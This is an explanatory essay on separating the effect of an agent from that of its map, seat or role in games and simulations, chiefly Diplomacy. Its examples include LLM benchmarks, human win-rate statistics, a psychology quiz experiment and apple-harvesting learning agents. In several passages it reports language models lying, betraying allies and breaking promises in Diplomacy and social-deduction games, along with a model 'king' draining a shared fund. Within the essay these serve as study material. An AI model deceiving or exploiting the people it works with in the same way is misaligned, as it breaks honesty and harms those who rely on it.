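# Separating the effect of map, starting position and role from the effect of the agent in multi-agent games and simulations

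## What does it mean to separate an agent from its position?

Players in a game, or computer programs in a simulated market or war, differ in ability and temperament. They also start in different places, hold different powers and have different neighbours, and both kinds of difference affect their results. To learn about a player from its results, we have to work out how much came from the player and how much from its position. This problem arises in sports ratings, social psychology and, more recently, tests of AI systems. The board game Diplomacy is a convenient main example because its seven starting positions are unequal and people have recorded the results of a very large number of games.

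In June 2025 the online publication Every had large language models play Diplomacy against one another, with each model running one country. OpenAI's o3 won far more often than any other model. Every's *AI Diplomacy* said that the best models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". Firstpost's news report *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) attributed o3's success over 15 games to manipulation and deceit, but did not mention which countries o3 had played.

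Suppose o3 played Turkey in one of those games. In the human games that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) gathered for *No Press Diplomacy*, Turkey won outright 7.2% of the time, more than any other country, and Italy 3.6%, the least. A win as Turkey would therefore be partly due to the position, and some of the admiration for the model's cunning would be misplaced. Adjusting for position can also increase the credit due to the model. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025) singled out a game in which o3 assured Germany of its friendship while arranging Germany's downfall, and o3 was playing Italy, the country that won least often in the human games.

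### The rules of Diplomacy, briefly

In Diplomacy, seven players each command one European power at the start of the twentieth century: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map contains 34 supply centres, and a power can maintain one army or fleet for each centre it owns. Russia starts with four centres and the others with three. The first power to own 18 wins outright. Many games end before then, when the survivors agree to a draw or the organisers stop play at a fixed date.

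On each turn, all the players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. Every unit has a strength of one, and each support adds one. The stronger side takes the province, without any dice, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. An attack on a supporting unit cancels its support. Units can support those of other countries, so the extra strength often comes from a neighbour. Much of a player's success therefore depends on who the neighbours are and what they want, and this depends partly on where the player starts.

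In *full press* games, players exchange private messages between turns, and their promises are not binding. In *no press* games they send no messages, but Paquette and colleagues point out that they can still signal through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit without being asked.

Games that end without a winner need a scoring rule, and the choice of rule affects how well each player appears to have done. If a game stops with five survivors on 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, a rule that splits the points equally gives each of them 20%. A rule that scores players in proportion to their centres gives the leader 10/34, or about 29%. The *sum-of-squares score* divides the square of a player's centre count by the sum of all players' squared counts, which gives the leader 100/250, or 40%, and each of the two smallest powers 25/250, or 10%. Squaring rewards a player for pulling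 ahead of the others, so an agent that plays safe for a draw will look better under the equal split than under the sum of squares.

### Three claims about one victory

A few terms help to separate an agent from its position. A *seat* is an agent's starting position, role and place in the order of play. A *role* comes with its own powers, information or goal, as with the buyer and seller in a bargaining game. The *map layout* is the arrangement of regions, borders, resources and entrances. All agents in a game share one layout, but it may put one seat in a sheltered corner and another between three rivals. *Capability* is how well an agent can achieve a goal when it tries. A *disposition* is an agent's stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as keeping or breaking promises.

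A spectator of Every's games might conclude that o3 won, that it is skilled and that it is ruthless, and each conclusion needs different evidence.

An agent's win is a result in particular games under a particular scoring rule. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that grew out of Every's games. Each tested model played France in 20 full-press games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and play stopped in the game year 1925. The score added the years a model survived, the centres it held at the end and a bonus for winning early. o3 came first with 41.2 points. A model could rank high without winning outright, by surviving with many centres.

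Calling an agent skilled is a claim about its capability, which means it should do well from other seats and against other opponents. Results can also understate capability if the agent does not play to win. Duffy and colleagues noticed that models wasted many turns holding still, and rewrote the instructions to push them to attack ("Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards"). Devstral-Small, playing France both times, went from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10 with the new instructions. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether the instructions are part of the agent or part of its surroundings. In most published comparisons, "agent" covers a model together with its instructions and the software around it.

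Winning is poor evidence of a ruthless disposition. In the same benchmark, the models Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored about the same from the same seat, with 40.6 and 39.5 points. But when the researchers used another language model to track promises over eight games for each model, they found that Kimi-K2 had broken 51.2% of its promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash 35.2%.

Roles make it even harder to infer an agent's character from its conduct. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Patel (2026) had AI models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team tries to kill off the good players before they identify and execute its leader, the Demon. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran the evil team. The Demon posed as an investigator and accused one of its own helpers at the helper's suggestion. The good players executed the helper, found that the accusation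 was true, and trusted the Demon for the rest of the game. Patel rightly treats this impressive planning as evidence of capability, but it is very weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra likes to deceive, because any competent player on the evil team has to lie.

A disposition should also persist when the situation changes, and some apparent dispositions seem not to. *When Agents Lie*, a 2026 study, had agents built on three frontier models play six repeated games in which they wrote down a private plan, announced an action to the others and then acted. The agents had planned most of their departures from what they announced, but the rate of planned deviation was "not a fixed model property". Every remarked, more casually, that DeepSeek's R1 had a habit of "changing personality based on which country it played". If that holds up, part of what looked like R1's personality came from the combination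 of R1 and the country it was playing.

### The parts of an outcome

Statisticians usually handle a mixture of causes by writing the outcome as a sum:

outcome = average + agent effect + seat effect + interaction + effect of opponents + chance

The *agent effect* is the average change in outcome due to the agent, across all seats. The *seat effect* is the average change due to the seat, across all agents. The *interaction* is the part of the outcome that depends on the pairing of agent and seat. For example, an agent may defend a corner better than its general skill and the corner's general value would predict. The *opponent effect* is the change due to who holds the other seats, and *chance* is whatever differs between repeats of the same match. Diplomacy has no dice, but chance still enters when language models play it, because their replies vary from run to run.

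An invented example shows how the terms combine. Two agents, A and B, collect points in a game with two seats, North and South, and the higher total wins. The average score is 50. The agent effects are +5 for A and −5 for B, and the seat effects are +15 for North and −15 for South. The example leaves out interaction and chance for now. A and B only play each other, so the effect of opponents needs no separate term.

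| | in North | in South | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 + 5 + 15 = 70 | 50 + 5 − 15 = 40 | 55 |
| Agent B | 50 − 5 + 15 = 60 | 50 − 5 − 15 = 30 | 45 |

If B sits in North and A in South, B wins 60 to 40. Someone who saw only that match would conclude that B is the better player. When they swap seats, A wins 70 to 30. Over both seats, A averages ten points more than B, which is the difference in skill built into the example.

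This is more complicated when agent and position interact. Suppose that A is especially suited to North and B to South, so that each gains 7 points in the seat that suits it and loses 7 in the other. A now scores 77 in North and 33 in South, and B scores 53 in North and 37 in South. The averages are still 55 and 45, but A would lead by 24 points if we tested both agents only in North, and B would lead by 4 if we tested them only in South.

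Duffy and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they had every model play France. This meant no model could outrank another because it drew a better country. But the comparison still combines each model's general skill with any special fit it has with France, and the results can't be used to separate the two. The researchers list the use of a single country as one of the study's limitations and recommend testing all seven.

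### Confounding is not noise

In the simple version of the example, an analyst might have only the match in which B sat in North and won by 20 points. That margin is North's 30-point advantage over South minus A's 10-point advantage in skill, but the analyst sees only the 20-point result. The same margin would appear if the seats were equal and B were 20 points better, or if the agents were equal and North were worth 20 points. This problem is called *confounding*, which means that two possible causes vary together, so the data fit either of them.

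Playing more games reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of position. Suppose B's margin varies by chance from game to game with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average margin over *n* games then has a standard error, its typical distance from the long-run value, of 30/√*n*, which is 3 points after 100 games and 0.3 after 10,000. But if B sits in North every time, the average settles at 20. An analyst who attributes the whole margin to the agents will conclude that B is better by 20 points when it is worse by 10. This 30-point error is as large after 10,000 games as after one, and the smaller standard error will make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion.

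Partial confounding can also mislead. If A plays North in 70 games out of 100 and South in the rest, with B always opposite, A averages 61 points and B 39. The gap of 22 is more than twice the true gap of 10, and extra games in the same proportions would again only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. Anything that makes some agents more likely to get certain seats can have this effect, such as letting the players choose their seats, or always listing the models in the same order when a program assigns countries.

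At the top of the Diplomacy benchmark's table, o3 scored 41.2 ± 3.1 points and Kimi-K2 scored 40.6 ± 3.7, so 20 games each were too few to show which was better. Several hundred more games as France would probably reduce the noise enough to show which model plays France better against six copies of Devstral-Small, but they would not show how either model would do as Austria.

### Had another agent sat there

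The arithmetic addresses a causal question: what would have happened if another agent had played the same position, with everything else unchanged? If o3 wins as Turkey, its skill explains the win to the extent that another agent, playing Turkey in the same game, would have done worse. The question is incomplete unless the replacement is specified. Nearly any competent player will seem to have earned its win as Turkey if the replacement is a model that issues illegal orders, but the answer may be quite different if the replacement is a strong human.

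Nobody can observe both versions of a single game, but experimenters can compare averages as long as nothing ties particular agents to particular seats. The simplest way to ensure this is to assign seats at random, as the AI company Softmax does in its Diplomacy environment. Players there also know one another only by country, such as FRANCE or RUSSIA, so an agent cannot reward or punish another for what it did in an earlier game. Strong agents still sometimes get strong seats by chance, but this averages out over many games.

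Replacing one agent while keeping "everything else the same" is difficult because the other players react. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal description of a game with many players. Each player has a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible actions in each state of the game. A player's reward depends on everyone's actions, so the best policy for one player may depend on the policies of all the others. In Diplomacy, for example, there may be no single best way to play Turkey against every set of six opponents. A different agent playing Turkey would also send different messages and provoke different attacks. These reactions are part of the effect of replacing the agent, so the experimenter keeps the same six other players but lets their moves change.

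An agent effect is therefore always relative to a pool of opponents. Duffy and colleagues observed that Kimi-K2 played aggressively and dominated weaker opponents, but was much more restrained against stronger ones. A benchmark with six weak opponents would show only the aggressive style. The rules can also change the gap between two agents. With messages allowed, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, a difference well within chance. When the researchers banned messages and ran the same test, the gap grew to 3.1 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). They guess that o3's good relations with its neighbours had made it reluctant to take their territory. The sum with its single "agent effect" is thus a simplification, and it becomes less useful the more agents' rankings change from one set of opponents to another.

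### The quiz experiment

Psychologists had studied people's failure to make this separation long before anyone tested language models. In 1977 Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz published an experiment based on a general-knowledge quiz. *The Correspondence Bias* (Russell, 1992) describes its design. University students took part in pairs, with one randomly chosen as questioner and the other as contestant. The questioner wrote ten challenging questions, put them to the contestant and said whether each answer was right. Afterwards both students rated their own and each other's general knowledge relative to their peers. In a second experiment, observers watched the quiz and also gave ratings.

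Contestants rated the questioners as more knowledgeable than themselves, and observers also put the questioner above the contestant. The questioners did not show the same tendency. Because the draw was random, questioners as a group knew no more than contestants as a group, so the gap in the ratings came from the role. Each questioner picked ten facts that they knew and expected others not to know, so nobody saw what the questioner didn't know. The contestant had to answer whatever was asked. If the two had swapped roles, the other student would have looked more knowledgeable. Ross used the term "fundamental attribution error" for the general habit of underrating situations and overrating character as causes of behaviour. Russell and others prefer "correspondence bias", since it is often impossible to prove that a given judgement is mistaken.

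Not everyone accepts that the quiz reveals a failure of reasoning. *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996) reproduced the result in Australia and proposed that contestants were following a norm of modesty, under which it is polite to call the other person clever. This may account for how contestants rated themselves, but it explains the observers' ratings less well, because observers had no performance to be modest about.

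Russell tested 100 students in four groups to find conditions under which the bias would disappear. It disappeared in the group that learned both that the questioner had been given the questions and that the contestant had got six of them right. With those facts known, neither student had much of an advantage in displaying knowledge. When asked for their reasons, the students described using rules of thumb that normally work well. This suggests that people can allow for a role when the evidence makes its influence clear.

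Telling people about an arbitrary advantage seems to help less. *Inflated Applicants* reports an experiment in which contestants estimated weights and were arbitrarily assigned a lenient or a strict marker. The 156 participants saw the performances and the marking criteria, were told that the criteria were arbitrary, and then picked three contestants to bet on in a second round. Of these participants, 82% picked mostly leniently marked contestants. Their picks went on to get 3.56 out of 10 answers right, compared with 3.67 for the three contestants whose original estimates had been the most accurate.

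## How unequal are the starting positions in Diplomacy?

To allow for a starting position, we need to know how much it is worth. Diplomacy players have tried to measure this for decades, using records of games played by post, by email and on websites. Italy comes last in nearly all their counts, but the top country varies. Turkey won most often in the games Paquette and colleagues gathered, while France, Russia and Germany each come first in other collections.

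### Win rates with and without messages

In *The Statistician* (2006), Burton used a program to extract the results of 4,516 full-press and 4,262 no-press games from email play archives. Each game ended in an outright win or a draw shared equally among the survivors.

| | full press: won | full press: won or drew | no press: won | no press: won or drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 8.17% | 31.75% | 6.99% | 18.68% |
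| France | 7.48% | 39.30% | 13.21% | 38.41% |
| England | 6.46% | 35.09% | 7.34% | 27.66% |
| Germany | 6.39% | 30.42% | 9.76% | 29.73% |
| Turkey | 6.32% | 34.31% | 10.11% | 32.31% |
| Austria | 5.92% | 27.28% | 6.41% | 21.49% |
| Italy | 4.56% | 28.35% | 5.49% | 21.42% |

When players could exchange messages, 45% of games had a winner, so each of the seven powers would have won about 6.5% of games if their starting positions were equal. France won 1.6 times as often as Italy (7.48% of games against 4.56%). Without messages, 59% of games had a winner, and France won 2.4 times as often as Italy (13.21% against 5.49%).

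Burton measured the inequality by the *imbalance*, which is the standard deviation of the seven countries' rates divided by their mean. It is zero when all the rates are equal. For wins without messages, the mean is 59.31/7 = 8.47%, and the countries range from 4.74 points above it (France) to 2.98 points below it (Italy). The squares of the seven differences from the mean add up to 43.4. Dividing by six (one less than the number of countries, the usual correction for a small set) gives 7.24, whose square root is 2.69. The imbalance is therefore 2.69/8.47, or about 32%. For wins with messages, it is between 17% and 18%.

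Even a perfectly fair map would show some imbalance, because some countries would win more often by luck. Over 4,516 games in which every country had an equal chance, a country's win rate would typically differ from the average by about 0.4 percentage points, which gives an imbalance of around 6%. The actual imbalance is about three times as large in games with messages and about six times as large in games without them, so the starting positions are clearly unequal in both.

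Burton thinks that players win less often in full-press games because they can use messages to organise an alliance against the leader, which would also hold back the strongest seats. Russia is the exception, as it won more often than any other country with messages, but without them it fell to fifth in wins and last in wins and draws combined. Burton points out that Russia is the only country that cannot be sure of capturing a new supply centre in the first year without another player's agreement. It also relies on deals with its neighbours to keep units out of the provinces between them, and these deals are hard to arrange without messages.

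Some email games allowed only public messages, which went to all seven players. In The Diplomatic Pouch's *Broadcast-Only and No-Press Tables*, Russia won 9.2% of the public-message games that ended with a winner, compared with 20.5% for France. This fits Burton's explanation, since it is hard to make a deal against a player who can read the messages. But none of these comparisons is an experiment, because players chose which kind of game to join, and those who liked silent games may have played differently from those who liked to talk.

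### Other collections, other favourites

Russia's advantage is larger in older records. In Diplomacy World (2017), a magazine for players, Thaddeus Black analysed 3,621 games that finished between 1963 and 2000, most of them postal. Russia won 440 of these (12.2%), France 355 (9.8%) and Italy 217 (6.0%). The order of the middle countries depends on how draws are scored. England comes third and Germany fifth if the survivors of a draw share one point equally, but they swap places if only outright wins count.

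In 2021 a member of webDiplomacy, an online play site, posted results from 37,831 ranked games in the forum discussion *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?* The poster could not remember all the criteria for selecting the games. Another member objected that most of them involved inexperienced players, so the poster also counted a subset of 295 games in which each player had staked more than 100 of the site's points. Members treat high stakes as a rough sign of experience.

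| | all games: won | all games: drew | high stakes: won | high stakes: drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 10.90% | 17.55% | 3.7% (11 wins) | 34.2% |
| Turkey | 10.80% | 23.29% | 3.1% (9 wins) | 38.3% |
| France | 9.50% | 24.22% | 4.1% (12 wins) | 49.5% |
| Germany | 7.94% | 19.22% | 4.7% (14 wins) | 36.9% |
| England | 7.85% | 23.29% | 3.7% (11 wins) | 43.1% |
| Austria | 6.81% | 15.99% | 3.1% (9 wins) | 35.9% |
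| Italy | 5.25% | 18.57% | 2.0% (6 wins) | 38.0% |

In the high-stakes games, Germany moves from fourth place to first, and Turkey from second to joint fifth. These rankings are based on only 6 to 14 wins per country, and the poster advised readers to treat them with caution, so they are weak evidence that experienced players know how to win as Germany and how to contain Turkey.

By Burton's measure, the imbalance in wins is about 25% in both the large set and the small set of high-stakes games. On a fair map, luck would produce an imbalance of about 2% in the large set and about 31% in the small one, where each country has only ten or so wins. The 72 wins in the small set are therefore consistent with seven equal starting positions. They fit the proportions in the large set about equally well, so we can't tell from them whether experience changes the countries' ranking.

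The draws are more informative because there are more of them. France shared a draw in 49.5% of high-stakes games, ten points above the average for the seven countries. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three points, so France's advantage in reaching a draw seems to hold among experienced players too.

Face-to-face results also show how often each country is eliminated, meaning it loses all its units and centres. The World Diplomacy Database's elimination table includes about 4,600 tournament and league games from 2001 to 2010. Austria was eliminated in 34% of them, Germany in 25%, Russia in 23%, Turkey in 22%, Italy in 21%, England in 20% and France in 13%. Italy wins least often in most collections of games, but it survives about as often as England.

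### Why some countries do better

Twelve of the 34 supply centres are neutral at the start, and players spend most of the first year racing to capture them. *A Statistical Look at 1901*, by an anonymous player called The Scribe, records which powers took which centres in 600 email games from 1993 to 1997. France took Spain in 83% of games and Portugal in 81%, and no rival can realistically reach either in the first year. Germany took Holland in 89% and Denmark in 83%. Italy took Tunis in 88% but hardly ever took another neutral centre. On average, Germany and France each gained 1.9 centres in the first year and Italy gained 1.1.

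Russia finished the year with the most centres, 5.5 on average, but largely because it starts with an extra centre and unit. Its gain of 1.5 centres was smaller than Germany's. Russia also needs the extra unit to help cover a long frontier, from Scandinavia to the Black Sea.

A country's strength depends on more than a fast start. Turkey's early gain of 1.2 centres was barely larger than Italy's, but Turkey has won more often than Italy in every collection described here. Its advantage is its corner position on the map. In an essay in Diplomacy World, Allan Calhamer, who invented the game, counted how many neighbours each country might have to fight or bargain with in the opening years. Turkey has two. England, France and Italy have three, Russia and Austria have four, and Germany has five. Calhamer's early playing group had ranked the countries' strength based on experience, with Turkey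 first and Germany last, and the ranking closely followed the number of neighbours.

Having few neighbours helps a country to survive. Self, in *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy*, examined 635 completed games from the early years of email play and found that the three corner countries, England, France and Turkey, were almost 50% more likely than the other four to share in a draw. The advantage may grow as countries drop out. Calhamer observes, in the part of his essay that appears in the online magazine The Diplomatic Pouch, that the last four countries often form a diamond, in which two countries have three neighbours and two have only two. Countries that began at the edge of the map are more likely to hold the safer positions with two neighbours.

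Windsor, in *Geography is Destiny*, blames Italy's poor record on a lack of neutral centres. After taking Tunis, which is isolated, Italy usually has to attack another country's home centres with only four centres of its own. France can often reach six units before it attacks anyone's home centres. The number of neighbours cannot explain Italy's record, because France has just as many.

Windsor also counted the fewest moves each country needs to reach 18 centres if nobody resists. Russia needs 29, Austria and Germany 33, Italy 36, France 38, and England and Turkey 44. Consistent with this, Russia's wins in Self's games came about two years earlier than most other countries', and half of all the wins in the game years 1905 to 1907 were Russian. But the number of moves is a poor predictor of how often a country wins, since France wins more often than Germany despite needing more moves.

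Part of the reason is the *stalemate line*, a chain of provinces that defenders can hold forever by supporting one another, because only a limited number of attacking units can reach each province. The most important stalemate line separates the north of the map from the south. Austria, Germany and Italy must cross it to win by their shortest routes, while France and Russia can build new units on both sides. Austria also struggles to build the fleets it would need to win in the south, because it has only one port, which is next to an Italian home centre.

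Windsor tried to combine these causes. He gave each country a "Fear Factor", which is higher the more its rivals' shortest routes to victory run through its home centres. Germany scored 51 and England 16. He then added each country's rank on this measure to its rank on distance. The resulting order put Austria above Turkey and Italy above Germany, contrary to the game records, so he moved Austria down a place because it has only one port and Italy down a place because it has no neutral centres. Both handicaps are real, but with only seven countries to rank, anyone who can choose the handicaps after seeing the results can explain almost any order. Windsor's individual observations about the map are more convincing than the match between his final ranking and the records.

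### Who gains when a neighbour gains

A country's prospects also depend on how its neighbours fare. Calhamer proposed tracing this by scoring each country that has done unexpectedly well after the first moves as +1, and each that has done badly as −1. Each country then gets the sum of its neighbours' scores with the sign reversed, because a strong neighbour is a threat and a weak one is an opportunity.

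Suppose Italy and Austria launch a successful joint attack on Turkey. Italy and Austria start with +1 and Turkey with −1. Germany borders both attackers, so it receives −2. France borders only Italy and receives −1. Russia borders Austria and Turkey, which cancel out, and England borders none of the three, so both get 0. Austria loses a point because Italy has grown but regains it because Turkey has shrunk, so it ends with +1. Italy loses a point because Austria has grown and does not border Turkey, so it ends with 0. The attack therefore helps Austria more than Italy.

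Calhamer repeated the calculation using the new scores. England rose from 0 to +3 because its neighbours France and Germany were worse off. After one more round, all seven scores were negative, from −7 for Turkey to −16 for Germany, and mostly reflected the number of neighbours rather than the original event. Calhamer admitted that the starting scores were also a matter of judgement. The method is useful for seeing which powers are likely to benefit from an event, but not by how much.

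Game records contain a similar effect. Russia usually tries to take Sweden in the first year, and a German fleet in Denmark can block it. Burton's second article, in The Diplomatic Pouch, covers 8,525 games, each worth one point that survivors split in a draw. Russia's average share was 8.3 percentage points lower when Sweden stayed neutral than when Russia captured it. Germany's was 2.0 percentage points higher and England's was 4.9 higher, even though Germany has to do the blocking.

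Judging the English player by the result gives it credit for Germany's move. The player may deserve some of that credit, since England has good reason to persuade Germany to block Russia, but we can't tell from a list of captured centres who persuaded whom.

Calhamer suggested an experiment to separate the number of neighbours from the other advantages of a starting position. He noticed that five alliances (Germany–Russia, Germany–Austria, Germany–Italy, Russia–Austria and England–France) would leave every country with exactly two potential enemies. The rules of his experimental game would enforce these alliances by closing the provinces between allies and banning attacks on each other's centres and units. Any remaining inequality would come from something else, such as sea defences or early access to neutral centres. He offered the experiment as a way for players to clarify their thinking,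 and reported no results.

### Do win rates measure the map?

Burton's rates fairly estimate the seat effect in his games only if each country had equally good players on average, which may not have been true. Players in email games could submit a list of the countries they preferred, and Self printed a recommended list, with France first, for readers to copy. If keener players read such articles and got France more often, some of France's success is due to them rather than to the starting position. Correcting for this requires estimating player strength and seat strength together.

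Beginners' mistakes also affect some seats more than others. One member of the webDiplomacy forum argued that a count including beginners only shows which countries are "easy" for beginners. Another had heard that Russia looked strong in postal games largely because it gained the most when other players forgot to send orders. That is hearsay, but Calhamer also remarked that Russia's apparent strength in postal play shrank as players gained experience.

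Scoring rules change what people are trying to do. About 70% of webDiplomacy's games without messages ended in an outright win under a rule that rewarded players for each centre they held, even when someone else had won. Under a rule that gave everything to the winner and split draws equally, about 40% did. Losing players have more reason to stop a leader when they will otherwise get nothing. A country like Russia, which wins often but draws rarely, will look better when more games end in wins. In the forum thread *How often do games draw?*, an experienced player complained that scoring by centres leaves a crippled country with little to play for, and that people often give up mid-game. Their neighbours then have an easier time for reasons unrelated to the map.

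A reputation for strength can also make a seat weaker. Burton suspects that many people attack Russia at the start of silent games because they expect others to join in. The Scribe similarly stayed anonymous because he feared that opponents who knew he had written a scholarly article would treat him as a threat.

A reputation for weakness can be just as harmful. Andrew Goff, a tournament player, argued in the same 2017 issue of Diplomacy World that Italy had suffered from a "cruel feedback loop". Players expected Italy to do badly, so they gave little weight to its promises and threats, and it did badly. He added that few players had tried to work out how to play it well. An expert commenting on a bot's game in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) called the bot "just like most human players: rubbish at Italy". Goff wrote that by 2017 Italy was achieving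 its best tournament results on record, but he gave no figures.

According to the elimination table in the World Diplomacy Database, Italy was eliminated in 24% of face-to-face games in 2001–2003 and 19% in 2015–2018, while the average for all seven countries barely changed, from 25% to 24%. The map was the same throughout, so if Italy's improvement is real, it must have come from the players or the rules of their tournaments. The evidence is modest, because the later period has only about 540 games and surviving is not the same as winning.

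Attempts to redesign the map have run into the same difficulty. Powell (2006), in *Gamers' Guide to 1900*, complained that Diplomacy "does not have a level playing field" and described a version meant to be fairer. For instance, it gave Germany a fourth centre and unit and moved an Italian home centre away from the Austrian border. In the first trial, Powell made Iceland a supply centre, and Britain won by a huge margin. After 40 completed games on a later version of the map, Powell added a special rule for Russia. After another 63, he decided that the rule had not worked and replaced it. That decision may have been hasty, because if about 60% of games have a winner, 63 games give each country an average of only five or six wins, too few to tell a good rule from a bad one.

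Balance therefore depends on the rules and the players as well as the map, and a correction taken from one group of games may be wrong for another. Turkey had 13.9% of all wins in Burton's full-press games, slightly less than the one in seven expected if the seats were equal, but 18.3% in the large webDiplomacy collection. If o3 won as Turkey, Burton's figures would imply that the seat gave it no advantage, while webDiplomacy's would imply a substantial one. Both collections also come from human players, and language models may find different seats easy or hard.

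## What can a map do when all the agents are the same?

In a simulation, unlike in records of human games, an experimenter can rule out differences between the players by copying one agent. If seven copies of one program play Diplomacy against each other, no country has a better player than any other. If France still wins more often than Italy over thousands of games, the cause has to be the map or the rules. Such a run is an *identical-agents baseline*.

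In the sum of causes set out earlier, copies have the same agent effect and face the same opponents, so neither can explain a difference between seats. Repetition averages out chance, which leaves the seat effect and the interaction between the seat and this particular agent. The baseline can't separate these two. In the invented example with interaction, agent A scored 77 in North and 33 in South, while B scored 53 and 37. If scores don't depend on the opponent, North would outscore South by 44 points in a match between two copies of A, but by only 16 in a match between two copies of B. The example's true seat effect is 30 points, the average of the two. A single baseline therefore measures a seat's advantage for one kind of agent, and the experimenter has to repeat it with other kinds to find the seat's general effect.

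The results also have to be read separately for each seat. *DipLLM* (2025), a paper on a language-model Diplomacy player, gives 1/7, or about 14.3%, as the average sum-of-squares score of identical agents. The average would be the same on any map, even if France won every game, because the seven scores in a game always add up to 1. It is a fair baseline for an agent that plays all seven countries equally often, but not for one that only plays France. In the France-only benchmark by Duffy and colleagues, the right baseline is the score of a seventh copy of Devstral-Small playing France.

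Even when all the agents are the same, the effect of a role can depend heavily on which agent is used, so testing only one can be badly misleading. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a language model draw on a shared fund that doubled after each round, up to a limit. When all four had equal powers, the fund lasted all 12 rounds in each of five runs, both for groups of GPT-4o and for groups of GPT-4o-mini. Borah then made one copy a "king" who moved last and could take everything that was left. The GPT-4o king took about 30% of the remainder in an average round, and the fund still lasted in every run. The GPT-4o-mini king took 96%, and the fund collapsed almost at once.

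### The apple commons

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration of how much the map layout can affect a game. Twelve agents moved around a grid collecting apples in games of 1,000 steps. At each step, an empty apple site had a 1% chance of regrowing if there were one or two apples within two squares of it, 5% if there were three or four, and 10% if there were more. If there were none, it could not regrow, so agents that stripped a patch bare destroyed it for the rest of the game. Each agent gained by picking quickly, but if they all did so, the apples ran out.

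The agents could also fire a "time-out beam", which removed anyone it hit from the game for 25 steps. A hit did not directly change anyone's score, but the target could not collect apples while it was out, and chasing and aiming took up the shooter's time.

Every agent used the same learning algorithm, deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to keep exploring. Each agent had its own network and learned only from its own experience, so agents that started out equal could come to behave differently.

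The researchers needed measures that described the whole group. For equality they used

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i in one game and N is the number of agents. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Suppose four agents collect 40, 20, 20 and 20 apples. Three pairs of agents differ by 20, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to 120. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, which gives E = 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Equal harvests give E = 1. If one agent out of 12 took everything, E would be 1/12, or about 0.08.

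Their measure of peace is the average number of agents in play at each step:

P = (NT − total steps that agents spent in time-out) / T

where T is the number of steps in the game. If each of the 12 agents took four hits in 1,000 steps, they would lose 12 × 4 × 25 = 1,200 steps between them, and P would be (12,000 − 1,200)/1,000 = 10.8.

On a large open map, the agents' behaviour changed twice during training, although the map and the algorithm stayed the same. Over about the first 900 games, they learned to find apples and stopped firing the beam, which brought them no benefit. Then they became so good at picking that they stripped the map early in each game, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about the 1,500th game, the harvest recovered because the agents had started to fire the beam at one another, first when apples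 were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. With some agents always in time-out, fewer were picking and the apples had time to regrow.

Perolat and colleagues then trained 12 agents on each of four more maps, three of which had inner walls that enclosed separate regions. All 12 agents could use the beam. To see whether early success lasted, the researchers picked the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 games and followed it through the rest of training.

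| Map | Ways into each region | Apples | Advantage of the early leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entrance | one | same in every region | large, but faded |
| Uneven apples | one | denser in one corner | lasted |
| Porous walls | three | same in every region | none |
| No inner walls | open on all sides | same in every region | none |

The maps with evenly spread apples all had the same number of apples in the same places, so the walls account for the differences between them. Inequality was higher on the maps where an agent could close off a region more easily. An agent that guards a single entrance can keep the others out and let its own apples regrow. In a separate experiment on the open map, the researchers allowed only one of the 12 agents to use the beam. That agent settled in a small territory and harvested it sustainably, while the others exhausted most of the rest of the map.

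The first agent to learn this strategy on the single-entrance map took most of the apples for a long time, until the others caught up. On the map where apples regrew faster in one corner, the others never caught up, presumably because the leader had taken that corner. On maps with porous walls or no walls, learning the strategy first brought no advantage.

Perolat and colleagues call the first agent to learn exclusion "lucky", which seems right, since all 12 had the same algorithm and the same powers. The map then determined how long its advantage lasted. On the uneven map, one agent beat the other 11 again and again because it had learned something useful before they did. Someone who saw only the later games would naturally conclude that it was a better kind of agent, but if the researchers had rerun the training, another agent could just as easily have come out on top. Identical learners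 are thus a weaker control than identical finished programs, because small accidents during training can turn them into different agents.

### What a map does to learners

A map can change how well an agent does and, if the agent learns, which habits it develops. A scripted player that always walks to the nearest food will lose if it starts far from any, but its rule stays the same. Most language models in game benchmarks are also fixed, in the sense that their weights do not change while they play. The agents in the apple commons, by contrast, developed new habits, such as guarding an entrance, because the layout rewarded those habits.

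In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied this effect in a similar two-player game. They varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game after being tagged by the beam, but kept the learning algorithm the same. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired the beam more often if apples had been scarce or a tag had removed a rival for a long time.

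The researchers then took agents from the two extremes and matched them against each other in the same game. The average rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player did better by being aggressive, whatever the other did, but two aggressive players did worse than two peaceful ones. This pattern could only arise if the two kinds of agent kept behaving differently when they shared an environment. By then, at least within this game, their aggression or restraint had become a disposition that they had learned from their surroundings and brought with them.

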